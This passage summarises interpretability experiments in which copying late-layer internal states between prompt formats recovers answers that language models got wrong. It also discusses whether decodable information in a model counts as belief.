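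Another experiment is more informative because it kept the question the same and changed only the format of the prompt. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 questions that it got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the internal state at a late layer from the successful run into the failed one made the right token the most probable in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases. Copying from a successful run on a different question did so in at most 12%. The models could evidently retrieve these facts, but details such as writing "Q:" instead of "Question:" affected whether enough of the information reached the output. An output probability from one format can therefore understate what a model can retrieve.

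Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a decodable answer as a belief, since later layers may change or suppress it. Their revisions are another reason for caution, because an earlier version of the paper processed the final internal state incorrectly. For one model, the resulting top token matched the model's actual top token only 16% of the time. They corrected the error and withdrew a conclusion about differences between models.

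Hofweber and colleagues make a related distinction between carrying information and believing it. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs about them. Unlike in snow, information in a model can affect what the model does. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the decodable signal for the right answer from a middle layer, the answer's final logit fell by 1.4 to 3.5 relative to its main rival's, which cuts its odds against that rival by a factor of about 4 to 33. Removing a random signal of the same size had almost no effect. They still need to check which questions belong in this comparison, because repeated questions may have mixed up some of the records. If the result holds, the information helps determine the answer, as a belief would, even when it is too weak to make the model answer correctly.
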